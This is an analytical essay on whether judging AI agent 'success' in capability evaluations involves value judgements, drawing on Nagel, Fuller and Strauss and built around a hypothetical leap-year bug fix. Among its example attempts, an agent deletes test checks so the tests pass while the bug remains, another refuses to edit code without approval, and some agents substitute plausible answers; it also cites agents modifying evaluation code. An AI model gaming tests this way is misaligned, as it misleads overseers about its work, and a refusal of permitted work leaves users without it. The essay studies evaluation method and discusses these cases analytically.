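# Whether capability evaluations of AI agents can avoid value judgements about task success

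## What an agent evaluation records and what a value judgement is

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is able to do. Researchers distinguish it from a propensity test, which concerns what a system tends to do; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the distinction in roughly those words. Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that developers, users and independent evaluators run capability evaluations to follow trends in what models can do and to inform decisions about using them.

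Many of these tests now concern agents, meaning AI models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent evaluation usually ends in a verdict that the agent succeeded or failed at the task. "Success" is normally a word of approval, and somebody had to decide beforehand what would count as one, even though the verdict looks like a plain matter of fact. This raises the question of whether a person can report a success without judging what is good, acceptable or worth doing. Philosophers of science asked the same question about other subjects long before AI agents existed.

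### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts with a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The inputs include written instructions. The evaluator also gives the agent an environment to work in, such as a copy of a program's code or a mock airline database, and tools for reading and changing it.

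The agent then works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model continues from there until it submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A complete run is called an attempt. Evaluators usually run several because the same model can behave differently each time.

Next, a grader applies the success criterion, the stated condition for counting an attempt as a success. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another AI model with a written rubric. Graders also differ in what they examine. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, a complete record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

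The evaluator can turn these verdicts into a score in more than one way. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Anthropic recommends both scores, depending on what the product needs. One success may be enough when a programmer can pick the best of several drafts, but an airline's customers expect the agent to behave well every time.

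Last comes the claim of capability, for example "this agent can fix bugs". That claim goes beyond the score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that it is an inference, and that whoever draws it already presupposes some theory of what being capable means. Most evaluators, on their account, tacitly use the oldest and simplest one, classical test theory. It treats an observed score φ as the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

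φ = θ + ε

If the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability, an evaluator can treat the mean of many verdicts as the capability. Jo and Wilson doubt that this suits AI models, whose performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question and the model's settings. The result also depends on the theory used. Under item response theory, which accounts for how difficult and how informative each question is, two models with the same share of correct answers can have different estimated abilities.

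### One bug, four endings

Suppose a small accounting program prints the wrong date on invoices due on 29 February, and two of its forty tests fail for that reason. An evaluator gives an agent a copy of the code, a command line and one instruction, which is to fix the bug so that the program's tests pass. Here are four ways the attempt might go.

- (a) The clean fix. The agent finds the line that miscounts the days in February and corrects it. All forty tests pass.
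- (b) The ugly fix. The agent leaves the faulty routine in place, pastes a second date routine of 400 lines beside it and sends leap-year invoices through the copy. The dates are now right and all forty tests pass, but no maintainer (the person who looks after the program) would accept the code.
- (c) The altered tests. The agent opens the two failing tests and deletes the lines that check the date. All forty tests pass. The invoices are still wrong.
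- (d) The refusal. The agent replies that it will not change code that handles money without the owner's approval, and stops. Two tests still fail.

Similar awkward endings occur in real evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of code that passed evaluation but that maintainers would not merge, agents that modified the evaluation code, and evaluators who scored refusals as failures.

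Kirgis and colleagues divide an evaluation log into the inputs to the agent, its step-by-step execution, and the outputs, which include the grader's decision. Without that decision, a full log is a list of events: the files the agent opened, the lines it changed, the text that the test program printed. Two people who disagree about whether the altered tests count as a success can agree about every entry, because a list of edits does not show which edits the evaluator wanted. CAISI separated these kinds of information when it searched its old transcripts for cheating. According to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body), it gave the reviewing AI models the transcript and, as separate items, the original score and information about the intended solution.

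The verdict depends on the criterion, as the following comparison of three possible ones makes clear.

| Attempt | All tests pass as the agent left them | All tests pass in their original form | A maintainer would accept the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Clean fix | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) Ugly fix | yes | yes | no |
| (c) Altered tests | yes | no | no |
| (d) Refusal | no | no | no |
| Share of successes | 75% | 50% | 25% |

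The events are the same in every column, but the success rate ranges from 25% to 75%. If the evaluator excludes the refusal on the grounds that it is not evidence about ability, the rates become 100%, 67% and 33%.

There is a respectable argument for separating refusal from inability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". The agent that refused did not try. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction using a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. A record that the agent failed can therefore be true of the attempt but poor evidence of what the agent is unable to do.

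### Where a value might come in

Values might affect the result at five points: choosing the task, setting the criterion, applying it, accepting the claim of capability, and acting on that claim. People can easily argue about one of these while thinking of another.

Somebody chose the invoice bug because they thought bug-fixing was worth measuring. That choice reflects what people care about, though it may not matter much to the verdict. In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel (1961) considered the same point about social scientists, who study what they think is important, and replied that physiologists do so too. A physiologist who studies how the body keeps its temperature constant is following an interest, but this doesn't weaken the evidence for the findings.

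Setting the criterion is more troublesome, since the criterion alone accounts for the differences between the table's columns. Harding and Sharadin hold that testing an ability requires a success condition, and that fixing one means choosing what counts as success. The evaluator may also write down something other than what they had in mind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* against confusing a criterion with the metric that stands in for it, because people who confuse them can no longer ask whether the metric is suitable. If the evaluator wanted the bug fixed and used passing tests as the metric, the altered tests passed while the bug remained.

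How much judgement a grader needs depends on how the criterion is worded. Counting passing tests requires no opinion about the code, but deciding whether "a maintainer would accept the change" requires a good deal, and two maintainers may differ over the 400 lines. Anthropic's guide gives the rule of thumb that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a good task. A task that meets this rule keeps the grader's personal taste out of the result, but its criterion may still reflect values, since two experts might agree because they share them.

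An evaluator must also decide how much evidence is enough to infer a capability from a score. Four attempts at one bug, for example, are weak evidence for the claim "this agent can fix bugs". Philosophers of science have long debated the separate question of whether the consequences of being wrong should affect that decision.

There is little dispute that acting on a claim about an agent involves value judgements. Kirgis and colleagues write that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) mentions procurement. A bank and a hobbyist could accept the same claim about an agent, but only the hobbyist might install it. Kirgis and colleagues would let those who deploy an agent decide which risks matter and how much of each is tolerable.

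### Nagel's anaemic animal

Whether setting or applying a criterion involves a value judgement depends on what counts as a value judgement. Nagel thought that people who called a value-free social science impossible had confused two senses of "value judgement", and he used an example from biology to distinguish them.

An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is less able to keep its internal temperature constant. To find that an animal is anaemic, a physiologist has to compare what is known about it with a standard. The standard is somewhat vague, since a normal count varies with the individual, its age and the altitude at which it lives. The physiologist may also treat anaemia as a matter of degree. The finding therefore takes judgement and is in a sense an evaluation. Nagel called it a characterizing value judgement, meaning an estimate of how far a given instance has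 some recognised characteristic.

The physiologist might go on to say that anaemia is bad because it leaves the animal less able to maintain itself, and might be sorry that this animal has it. Nagel called this an appraising value judgement, a judgement that something deserves approval or disapproval.

Only one of the two depends on the other. A physiologist can find that an animal is anaemic without judging the anaemia bad, but nobody can consistently judge it bad without being able to say, independently of that judgement, that the animal is anaemic.

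In the accounting program example, "all forty tests pass" and "the bug is gone" are characterizing judgements, while "this was a shabby way to do it" is an appraising one. An agent can fail a test and still be appraised favourably. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic thought it had found a better solution for the user. The reverse can happen when evaluators test for dangerous abilities. Harding and Sharadin list writing effective phishing emails among the capabilities that people want to test for, and an evaluator can record a success at that without approving of it.

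A characterizing judgement can also be vague without becoming an appraising one. Two physiologists may disagree about a borderline blood count even if neither cares what happens to the animal, and two graders may disagree about the ugly fix in much the same way. Disagreement between graders is therefore weaker evidence of a clash of values than it might seem.

Ordinary words often describe and evaluate at the same time. Nagel noticed this in physics as well as in social science. A physicist who calls a chronometer inaccurate or a pump inefficient describes the device and also disapproves of the defect. "Success" seems to be such a word. Nagel held that one can always, in principle, separate the description from the approval, but the legal philosopher Lon Fuller disputed this for descriptions of purposive action.

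The two cases also differ in where the standard comes from, which Nagel had no reason to consider. His physiologist uses a standard of anaemia that the profession already recognises, but the evaluator of an agent often has to write the standard, and may choose any of the three in the table.

### A strong and a weak form of the question

In its strong form, the question is whether an evaluator can decide that an agent succeeded without relying on values at any point. Hardly any inquiry would pass that test. The physiologist in Nagel's example chose a subject out of interest, and Nagel allowed that the physiologist is committed to "the values of scientific probity". Failing on those grounds alone would therefore not distinguish agent evaluations from blood counts.

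The weak form of the question, which is narrower and more useful, is whether an evaluator can give the verdict without endorsing the criterion. The natural way to do so is to make a conditional success claim, of the form "relative to criterion C, the attempt succeeded". For example, an evaluator can say that the agent that altered the tests succeeded relative to the criterion that all tests, as the agent left them, pass, even if the evaluator thinks that criterion is foolish.

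The same applies to reporting what another person intended. According to NIST, the validity of a measurement in agent testing depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. A second evaluator can report that altering the tests went against the first evaluator's intent without sharing that intent.

But people tend to leave out the condition when they report results. Jo and Wilson complain that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. Someone who says that an agent "can fix 75% of bugs" is making an unconditional claim, and seems to vouch for the test as a fair measure of bug-fixing. Even so, vouching for a test doesn't commit the evaluator to approving of what the agent did. Someone who tests whether agents can write phishing emails may believe that the test measures the skill very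 well and hope that every agent fails it.

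## Whether describing a purposive action already evaluates it

To make a conditional success claim, an evaluator describes what an agent did and compares it with a criterion. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that people can separate those two steps when they describe a purposive action, meaning one that somebody performs to achieve something. His main opponents were legal positivists, who distinguish whether a law exists from whether it is good. But he used clams, dances and steam engines as examples, and his argument applies to any action that has a goal.

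Fuller (1958), in *Human Purpose and Natural Law*, claimed that "fact and value merge" whenever someone interprets events as purposive. He had presented the paper to the American Philosophical Association in 1956, with Ernest Nagel as commentator, and the two continued to argue in the journal *Natural Law Forum* until 1959. Neither persuaded the other, but Nagel made a concession that bears directly on the word "success".

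### The boy and the clam

Fuller's main example is a boy who does one thing after another to a small round object in his hand. Somebody watching cannot tell what he is trying to do until it becomes clear that he is trying to open a clam. Witherspoon (1958), in *The Relation of Philosophy to Jurisprudence*, explains on Fuller's behalf that knowing this lets the watcher predict that the boy will give up a certain way of handling the object, because it is a bad way to open a clam.

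The watcher predicts plain events, but does so by judging which ways of opening clams are good or bad. A watcher who refused to judge the boy's methods could list his movements but would not know why one stopped and the next began.

Fuller (1958), in *A Rejoinder to Professor Nagel*, went further and suggested that knowing the boy's purpose helps the watcher describe even the direction and size of his movements more accurately. He stressed that the example concerns a course of conduct and not a single act. The boy moves from one act to the next according to whether he judges that something is working, and the watcher has to take part "vicariously" in that judging to follow him.

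A person reading an agent's transcript is in much the same position. Suppose the agent in the invoice example changed a line, ran the tests, changed the line back and then edited a different file. A reader who knows that the agent had to find a leap-year bug will read the first edit as a wrong guess, while a reader who doesn't will see only that a line was changed and then changed back.

Fuller expected the objection that the existence of good and bad ways to open a clam does not show that opening clams is a good thing to do. He answered that a person's purposes are connected to one another. Suppose the boy puts the clam down and goes to an aquarium, where he can watch clams feeding and digging in the sand. He may have dropped his purpose, or he may have found a better way of pursuing what he already wanted. Fuller thought an observer could not tell which without sharing in the evaluation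 that led to the change.

This widens the purpose but doesn't show that the wider purpose is good. Fuller didn't claim to know how to show that either. According to Witherspoon, he assumed that human beings have some final purpose but denied that they can determine what it is by analysis and observation.

### Nagel's first reply

Nagel (1958), in *On the Fusion of Fact and Value*, thought that the example of the boy and the clam showed that facts can be separated from values. If someone watching the boy calls one of his actions bad, somebody can ask which action, and the answer has to describe something that happened. Nagel compared the watcher to a doctor who prescribes penicillin as good for pneumonia. This is a value judgement, but the doctor can make it competently only by knowing the patient's condition and what the drug does to the body. Nagel agreed that many people mix facts with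 their evaluations of them, which he found regrettable, but he did not think this proved that nobody can separate the two.

Nagel also called Fuller's thesis a tautology, true merely because of what its words mean. Anyone who studies purposive behaviour is by definition asking how well certain actions serve some goal, so it would be self-contradictory to insist that judgements about this have no place in the inquiry. He added that such judgements also occur when the system is purely physical, so long as the investigator treats it as directed at a goal. For example, somebody who studies a thermostat has to ask whether it keeps the room at the set temperature. In all these cases, he argued, the actions or parts have value only in relation to a specified end.

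Fuller protested that he was not foolish enough to present "evaluation equals evaluation" as an important truth. He had chosen the example of the boy and the clam to avoid that tautology. At first the watcher does not know what the boy is trying to do, so the watcher cannot yet be describing and evaluating at the same time. Fuller wanted to know whether the watcher can still keep evaluation out when describing how something purposive works.

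### Missed targets and a failed tango

The rejoinder gives stronger examples. In each, a person can easily say that something fell short but cannot, or need not, say in neutral terms what it was instead.

For instance, people can say that a marksman missed the target without tracing the path of the bullet, or that a dancer is trying to tango but not succeeding, even if they cannot describe his steps. Fuller knew that a philosopher would answer that such a judgement must be about some pattern of motions, so he imagined a court case about a tango. A night club hires a couple who say they can do all the standard ballroom steps, sacks them after their first tango, and is sued. The judge has to decide whether the club's witnesses must describe physical motions and leave the jury to work out whether these amount to a tango, or whether a witness may simply say that whatever the couple were doing,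 it was not a tango.

American courts had tried to hold witnesses to neutral description. Under the Opinion Rule, a witness who saw a car skid on ice could not say that it was going "too fast" but had to estimate its speed in miles per hour. Fuller believed that every careful student of the law of evidence had condemned the rule. A witness may be surer that the car was going too fast than of any figure for its speed. Fuller admitted that a jury can learn something from "too fast" only if the jury and the witness share some purposes.

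He saw the same difficulty in the law's general terms. Courts have no neutral list of negligent acts because people can miss the target in countless unpredictable ways, and only the word "misses" groups those ways usefully.

Fuller's most ambitious example is the existence of a legal order. He imagined one government whose officials ignore its published laws, another that publishes its laws in a cipher only the legislator can read, and a third that passes only retrospective laws. He supposed that nobody would see a legal order in any of them. Yet every real legal system has some badly drafted rules and some gap between the rules and what officials do. He concluded that whether a legal order exists is a matter of degree, which people measure by how far a system falls short of an ideal, and that a system can fall so far short that it is no longer a legal order.

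Fuller had earlier argued similarly about machines, writing that the questions "Is it a steam engine?" and "Is it a good steam engine?" overlap heavily when asked about a dubious assembly of parts. A critic, Samuel Mermin, suggested defining a steam engine by its parts and their arrangement, without mentioning how well it works. Fuller predicted that any such definition would contain hidden ambiguities, which people would have to settle by choosing the meaning that best described a machine fit to do a steam engine's work.

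### Several things called evaluation

In *Fact, Value, and Human Purpose*, Nagel (1959) replied that Fuller was using one word for several different activities and had exaggerated what a neutral description requires. A physicist who wants to know the mechanical advantage of a set of pulleys can ignore their weight and price, but a builder who may use them to lift materials cannot. Each needs an account adequate for their purpose, not a complete one. Deciding that an account is adequate is an evaluation, but that does not make the account itself evaluative. So a person who says that the marksman missed needs to know roughly where the bullet went, but not its trajectory.

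He used the same point against the claim about the boy's movements. A doctor measuring them to find out whether the boy has recovered from a crippling illness would not necessarily measure them more accurately after learning about the clam.

Nagel thought that the witnesses to the tango were recognising a kind of thing on incomplete evidence. People call a tree an oak after looking at its leaves and bark, without waiting for acorns, and call a passing bird a swallow without being able to describe its flight in detail. They have to weigh evidence, which one may call evaluation, but they aren't assessing the tree as a means to anything.

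Nagel replied that Fuller's negligence example mistook a vague word for an evaluative one. He granted that "negligence" has an evaluative component, since people call an act negligent because of its likely consequences. But he said the word is also vague, like "bald". For many acts, ordinary usage does not settle whether the word applies, so a court has to decide. He argued that the court still needs a partly neutral account of the act, or it would have nothing to decide about.

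On the Opinion Rule, Nagel replied that untrained witnesses may well be unable to separate fact from value. He thought the question was whether the distinction can be made explicit, and whether doing so makes people's evaluations more responsible.

An evaluator dealing with the invoice bug might do any of the things that Nagel distinguished:

| What the person is doing | An example from Nagel | The invoice bug |
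|---|---|---|
| Assessing a means to an end | Is penicillin good for curing pneumonia? | Does the new code print the right date? |
| Weighing incomplete evidence | Is this tree an oak, judging by its leaves and bark? | Do forty passing tests show that the bug is gone? |
| Settling a borderline case of a vague word | Is this man bald? | Does a second date routine beside the faulty one count as a fix? |
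| Approving or disapproving | Is it a bad thing that this animal is anaemic? | Was it shabby to delete the lines that check the date? |

Nagel's reply works well for most of Fuller's examples, but only partly for the tango. "That was not a tango" may classify the dance, as "that was not a swallow" classifies a bird. But "he is trying to tango and not succeeding" also compares what the dancer did with what he was trying to do, and the birds and trees in Nagel's examples were not trying to do anything. Saying that an agent failed to fix a bug is more like the second remark about the tango.

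### The kidney and the word "success"

Nagel addressed such words with an example from biology. An anatomist can identify a kidney by its gross structure, in terms most people would regard as non-evaluative. Biologists have also discovered that organs identified this way normally keep the blood in a certain chemical state. People may then make this capacity part of what they mean by "kidney". They may even require a kidney to keep the blood in an ideal balance, and whether a given organ is really a kidney then becomes a matter of degree.

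Nagel called this the functional sense of the term, and he conceded that using any term this way requires evaluative judgements. To find out whether an organ is a kidney in this sense, we have to assess how well it serves as a means to an end. He conceded the same for "legal order" as Fuller understood it. But he considered this the same tautology as before, because anyone who builds an assessment into the meaning of a word must make that assessment whenever they apply it.

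"Success at the task" seems to be a functional term, and a purer one than "kidney". A kidney that has stopped working is still a kidney to an anatomist, but "success" has no comparable non-functional sense. One successful repair of the invoice program might change a single line and another might rewrite the whole date routine, and they need have nothing in common except that they do what the task requires. Fuller made the corresponding point about misses. By Nagel's own concession, then, an evaluator who says that an agent succeeded is making an evaluative judgement.

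Even if describing a purposive action evaluates it, the judgement is only about how well something serves an end. A surgeon, for example, can report that a dictator's kidneys work perfectly without being pleased that they do.

An evaluator might try to avoid even this much by defining "success" through observable features alone, such as the test program reporting forty passes. A grader can then apply the definition without thinking about what the repair is for. Nagel would not have objected to such a definition, under which the agent that altered the tests succeeded.

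But Fuller's prediction about steam engines holds here. The wording leaves unclear whether the forty tests must be the original ones, and an evaluator who thinks they obviously must has settled the ambiguity by considering what the tests were for. Nagel is right that "relative to this wording, the attempt succeeded" is a statement of fact. But the wording was useful only as a stand-in for a working program, and Fuller is right that people return to the purpose when the wording is ambiguous.

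### Strauss on cruelty

The political philosopher Leo Strauss used a related argument against Max Weber, the sociologist who held that social scientists should understand the values of the people they study but not approve or disapprove of them. Nagel (1961) quotes the argument at length. Strauss suggested that people would laugh at a man who claimed to have written a sociology of art but had written a sociology of trash. He thought that a sociologist of religion likewise has to tell genuine religion from spurious, and that this is impossible without value judgements.

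Strauss's most powerful example is the concentration camp. He argued that if social scientists may not make value judgements, they may describe every act that a bystander could observe in a camp, and analyse the motives of the people who committed it, but they may not speak of cruelty. Yet any reader who was not completely stupid, he said, would see that the acts were cruel. He concluded that such a report would be "a bitter satire", and roundabout despite its claim to be straightforward.

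Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Unlike a functional term, it does not mean that something serves an end well. Nagel argued that people who call an act cruel normally characterise and appraise it at the same time, but that they can in principle separate the two judgements, even if the result is awkward. He made a similar point about judging whether a religious group's attitude to its gods is mercenary. A sociologist may have to rely on a total impression that is hard to itemise, which makes the judgement difficult but does not make it an expression of disapproval.

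Nagel's answer is easier to accept for "success" than for "cruel". People call a burglary successful without approving of it, but they rarely call an act cruel without condemning it. Strauss's argument is stronger when a criterion itself contains thick words. A grader who must judge whether an agent left the code "clean" or treated a customer "fairly" has to apply words that normally express approval, and may find it hard to apply them to new cases without sharing some of the attitudes behind them.

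### Means, ends and a car loan

Nagel, like the philosophers of science Herbert Feigl and Carl Hempel, held that whether a means will attain a stipulated end is an empirical question, even when people disagree about the end's value. In Nagel's example, economists may never agree on whether a society that guarantees everyone freedom from want is desirable, but given enough evidence they can agree that a purely competitive economy would not be sufficient to achieve it. Similarly, an anthropologist need not want more births to find out whether a fertility ritual increases fertility.

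A conditional success claim applies this method to a completed attempt, with the success criterion as the stipulated end.

Critics objected that people value means as well as ends. They argued that how someone achieves an end affects the total outcome, so even a seemingly purely factual statement about what leads to what involves a commitment to particular values.

Nagel tested this with the example of a man who urgently needs a car but cannot afford one. He can borrow the money from a bank or, interest-free, from friends, but he prefers the bank because he dislikes owing his friends financial favours. His values explain his choice, and the total outcomes of the two loans differ because one leaves him owing his friends a favour. But he buys the car in both outcomes, so "he could buy the car by borrowing from a bank" and "he could buy the car by borrowing from friends" are both true, however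 he feels about either loan.

A clean fix and an ugly fix can both make a program give the right dates. The ugly one leaves 400 extra lines to maintain, and a maintainer will care a good deal about that. But if correct dates are the stipulated goal, even a maintainer who detests the extra lines has no reason to deny that both fixes achieved it.

This answer to the critics works because Nagel stipulated an end that leaves out everything the man dislikes about borrowing from friends. If the man had wanted to get a car without owing anyone a favour, borrowing from friends would not have achieved his end. So whether the answer works depends on how much the description of the end includes.

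### When the task rules out some means

Suppose the man's aim is to buy a car without borrowing from friends. The means is now part of the end, but whether he achieved it is still a factual matter, because his friends either lent him the money or didn't. The same is true if an evaluator tells an agent to fix a bug without editing the tests. Anyone can compare the test files before and after, and an agent that altered them failed. As long as the evaluator writes the prohibition into the criterion, the grader can apply it without approving or disapproving of the forbidden means.

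Success is harder to determine when a prohibition attached to the goal itself calls for judgement. A man might want to buy a car "without imposing on his friends". If they gladly offer him a loan, people may disagree about whether accepting it is an imposition. An instruction to fix a bug "without making the program harder to maintain" raises the same difficulty if the fix is ugly. A grader can try to set aside personal taste and apply the standards that maintainers generally use, but cannot get the answer by comparing files.

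The hardest case is an unwritten prohibition. The agent was originally told to fix the bug so that the program's tests pass, but it was not told to leave the tests alone. Fuller borrowed a similar example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Somebody says, "Show these children a game", and the other person teaches them to throw dice. The speaker can object that they didn't mean that kind of game, even if they had never thought of dice. Fuller took this to show that people act within a framework of purposes, only some of which come to mind in a given case. On this view, an evaluator who says "I didn't mean you to delete the checks" is reporting a purpose they had from the beginning.

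Fuller thought that people often discover such purposes only when new cases come up, and he made up a series of lawsuits about a horse to show how:

- A thief sells a stolen horse to an innocent buyer. The court returns it to the owner, because a market for stolen goods would encourage theft.
- A swindler pays for a horse with a forged note. The court returns the horse to the owner, and holds that the swindler never acquired title to it.
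- The swindler resells the horse to an innocent buyer. This time the buyer keeps it, because trade would suffer if buyers had to investigate every earlier sale.
- The innocent buyer resells the horse to someone who has heard about the fraud. That person also keeps it. Otherwise the defrauded owner could make the innocent buyer's horse unsaleable just by publicising the fraud.
- The facts are the same, but the last buyer turns out to have forged the note.

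The reasoning in the fourth case seems to let the forger keep the horse. Fuller left the fifth decision to the reader, along with what he called the more onerous burden of explaining it. He thought that people who compare cases like these come to see more truly what they had been trying to do all along.

Nagel thought it a myth that people could have been aiming all along at a result none of them had ever considered. He agreed that a person can pursue a goal without constantly thinking about it. Someone going home from a friend's house might walk, catch a train and talk to companions without thinking of home, but he will have thought of it at some time. Nagel asked what reason there was to suppose that the first court had envisaged the problem that came before the fifth.

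The disagreement affects what kind of statement an evaluator makes when ruling on an attempt nobody foresaw. If the purpose already existed, the ruling is a finding about what somebody meant. Otherwise, it is a new decision about what the task should be, and the evaluator's values may well affect it.

The invoice example probably contains one of each. The instruction was to fix the bug, and the agent that altered the tests left the invoices wrong, so an evaluator can fail that attempt based on the purpose stated in the instruction. The ugly 400-line fix is different because the evaluator may never have had any view about whether the code should be easy to maintain. Failing it on that ground would add a requirement, which fits Nagel's description better than Fuller's.

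### Using a standard without endorsing it

The surviving part of Fuller's thesis is that a verdict of success requires a standard, not just a description of events. A grader who meets an attempt that the standard's author did not foresee must also understand what the standard is for. Nagel's concession about functional terms supports the claim that a standard is needed. He thought this trivial, but an evaluator overlooks it by treating "passed" as raw data, like the time at which a file changed.

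It is much less clear that the grader has to endorse the standard. Fuller's watcher shares in the boy's evaluations only vicariously. A watcher who thinks people should leave clams alone can predict as well as anyone which method the boy will drop. Fuller wrote that his three imaginary governments fall short of the ideal of a legal order "even of an order devoted to evil ends", although Nagel understood Fuller's legal order to be one that serves moral ends. An observer could therefore apply Fuller's ideal to a system whose aims they hate.

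Witherspoon tried to remove the distinction between using a standard and endorsing it. He wrote that what law is cannot be separated from what it is for, and that what it is for cannot be separated from what it ought to be. Nagel replied that anyone who says this has already accepted the distinction between what the law is and what it ought to be. The second claim also looks wrong for something like a phishing email, which has a clear purpose that nobody ought to pursue.

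In Fuller's example, an observer who knows the answer to a puzzle can often predict roughly how another person will go about solving it. An observer who doesn't know the answer has to work on the puzzle too, and Fuller thought that what this observer sees can no longer be separated from how they appraise it.

The evaluator in the invoice example knows which date the program should print. Suppose instead that the task is to propose a worthwhile research question, and the evaluator has no answer prepared. The evaluator then has to decide what makes a question worthwhile, and will probably grade by their own standards. They can still write those standards down and report success relative to them, and a reader who rejects the standards can discount the verdict. But the evaluator here does endorse the criterion, and may not notice how much of it they have left unwritten.

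Fuller later maintained his position in *A Reply to Professors Cohen and Dworkin*, where he described the issue as whether it is wise or necessary to interpret purposive actions as if they were non-purposive, and cited the philosophers Michael Polanyi and Charles Taylor in support. He has a good case that it is often unwise, because a report on an agent's attempt that never mentioned the task would be of little use to anyone who wanted to know what the agent can do.

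## Where assigned goals differ from a person's own purposes

The boy in Fuller's example sets his own standard for success. He is trying to open a clam, so an observer who learns his purpose learns both what he is doing and that leaving the clam shut would be a failure. If he only wanted to feel the shell, the same movements would be a different action, and leaving the clam shut would not be a failure.

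An evaluator who gives an agent a task cannot assume that the agent is pursuing it. The task is an assigned goal, meaning one that somebody else sets for the agent, whether or not the agent pursues it. The evaluator sets the standard for success, but the agent chooses the steps, which may serve a different goal. "It failed" could then mean that the agent did badly at what it was doing, or that it was doing something different.

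### Four standards for one task

At least four things could supply the standard of success for the invoice bug:

- What the task-writer wanted, which was invoices with the right dates.
- What the instructions say, which is to fix the bug so that the program's tests pass.
- What the grader checks. Suppose it is a program that runs the forty tests as the agent left them.
- What the agent's behaviour aims at, meaning the end that best explains the steps it took.

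In an agent evaluation, the result someone wants, the task the agent is assigned, what it does and what gets checked can all differ. They usually coincide when somebody fixes their own program, because the same person wants the result, decides what to do, does it and checks it.

| Attempt | Did the writer get what they wanted? | Did the agent do what the instructions say? | Did it pass the grader's check? | Did it achieve what it seemed to aim at? |
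|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Clean fix | yes | yes | yes | yes (right dates) |
| (b) Ugly fix | yes, unless they also wanted tidy code | yes | yes | yes (right dates) |
| (c) Altered tests | no | no, the bug remains | yes | yes (passing tests) |
| (d) Refusal | no | no | no | yes (no change without approval) |

The writer's wishes and the instructions agree here, but they could conflict. Suppose one of the forty tests wrongly required 1 March on an invoice due on 29 February. An agent that made the program print the correct date would give the writer what they wanted but break the instruction to make the tests pass.

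The last column shows why nobody measures bug-fixing by the agent's apparent aim. All four attempts succeed by that standard, including the one that changed nothing. People do refer to the apparent aim when they explain a failure, though. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) sorts the behaviour in 900 records of agents at work into four recurring patterns. In one pattern, the model replaces something missing with a plausible alternative. For example, an agent asked for the sales to a customer who is not in the database might report the sales to one with a similar name. The grader marks this wrong. Calling it "over-helpfulness", as the study does, describes what the agent seemed to be aiming at.

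### What "it tried and failed" adds

"The invoices still show the wrong date" describes an outcome, which an evaluator can compare with a criterion without having any view about what the agent was trying to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way for an agent that moves around a grid. A run succeeds if the agent's final position is the goal square, so even an object with no goals, such as a marble that rolled there, would meet the definition.

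Saying that an agent "tried to fix the bug and failed" adds a claim about what the agent was trying to do. That claim is false of the agent that refused and doubtful of the one that altered the tests, even though both left the invoices wrong. So an evaluator can correctly judge that the task failed but be mistaken in thinking that the agent tried to do it.

Researchers often explain goals with the example of a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the gap obvious by replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone did not reach the cheese, but it would be silly to say that it tried.

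Fuller's thesis about purposive action therefore applies to an agent's behaviour only if the evaluator describes that behaviour as purposive, which a conditional success claim doesn't require. But the evaluator usually also wants to make a claim about capability, and for that claim it matters whether the agent was trying.

### Capability as success when trying

Harding and Sharadin built their account of capability around this point. They started from the old idea that a person is able to do something if they would do it were they to choose or try to. The details matter because the word "try" is awkward to apply to language models.

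An evaluator first has to decide how to test an ability. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. The evaluator might show him a series of vases and count an answer as a success when it matches what the evaluator already knows about the vase. For adding two numbers, the success condition is that the output equals their sum. Harding and Sharadin take a success condition as given and don't say which one is right.

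They set three requirements. Kevin must succeed reliably, since he could get one vase right by luck. His ability must survive an occasional bad performance, since he doesn't lose it when the light is poor. And his successes must not be coincidental. If he has memorised the answers for these vases, his perfect score shows that he can recognise vases, but not that he can detect forgeries.

Their definition combines the three. A model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing that thing.

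They use "directed at" as a technical substitute for "trying", without claiming that models have intentions, and they test for it using only behaviour. An output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the evaluator makes a relevant change to the input and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt were instead "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the model would give the correct sum, but it would still answer 57 if 23 became 24, so its output would not be directed at adding.

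The evaluator has to choose changes that would lead to different behaviour under each explanation. In the invoice example, the evaluator could leave the bug in place but remove the two tests that detect it. An agent directed at fixing the bug should still correct the faulty line, while one directed at passing tests should leave it alone because every remaining test already passes.

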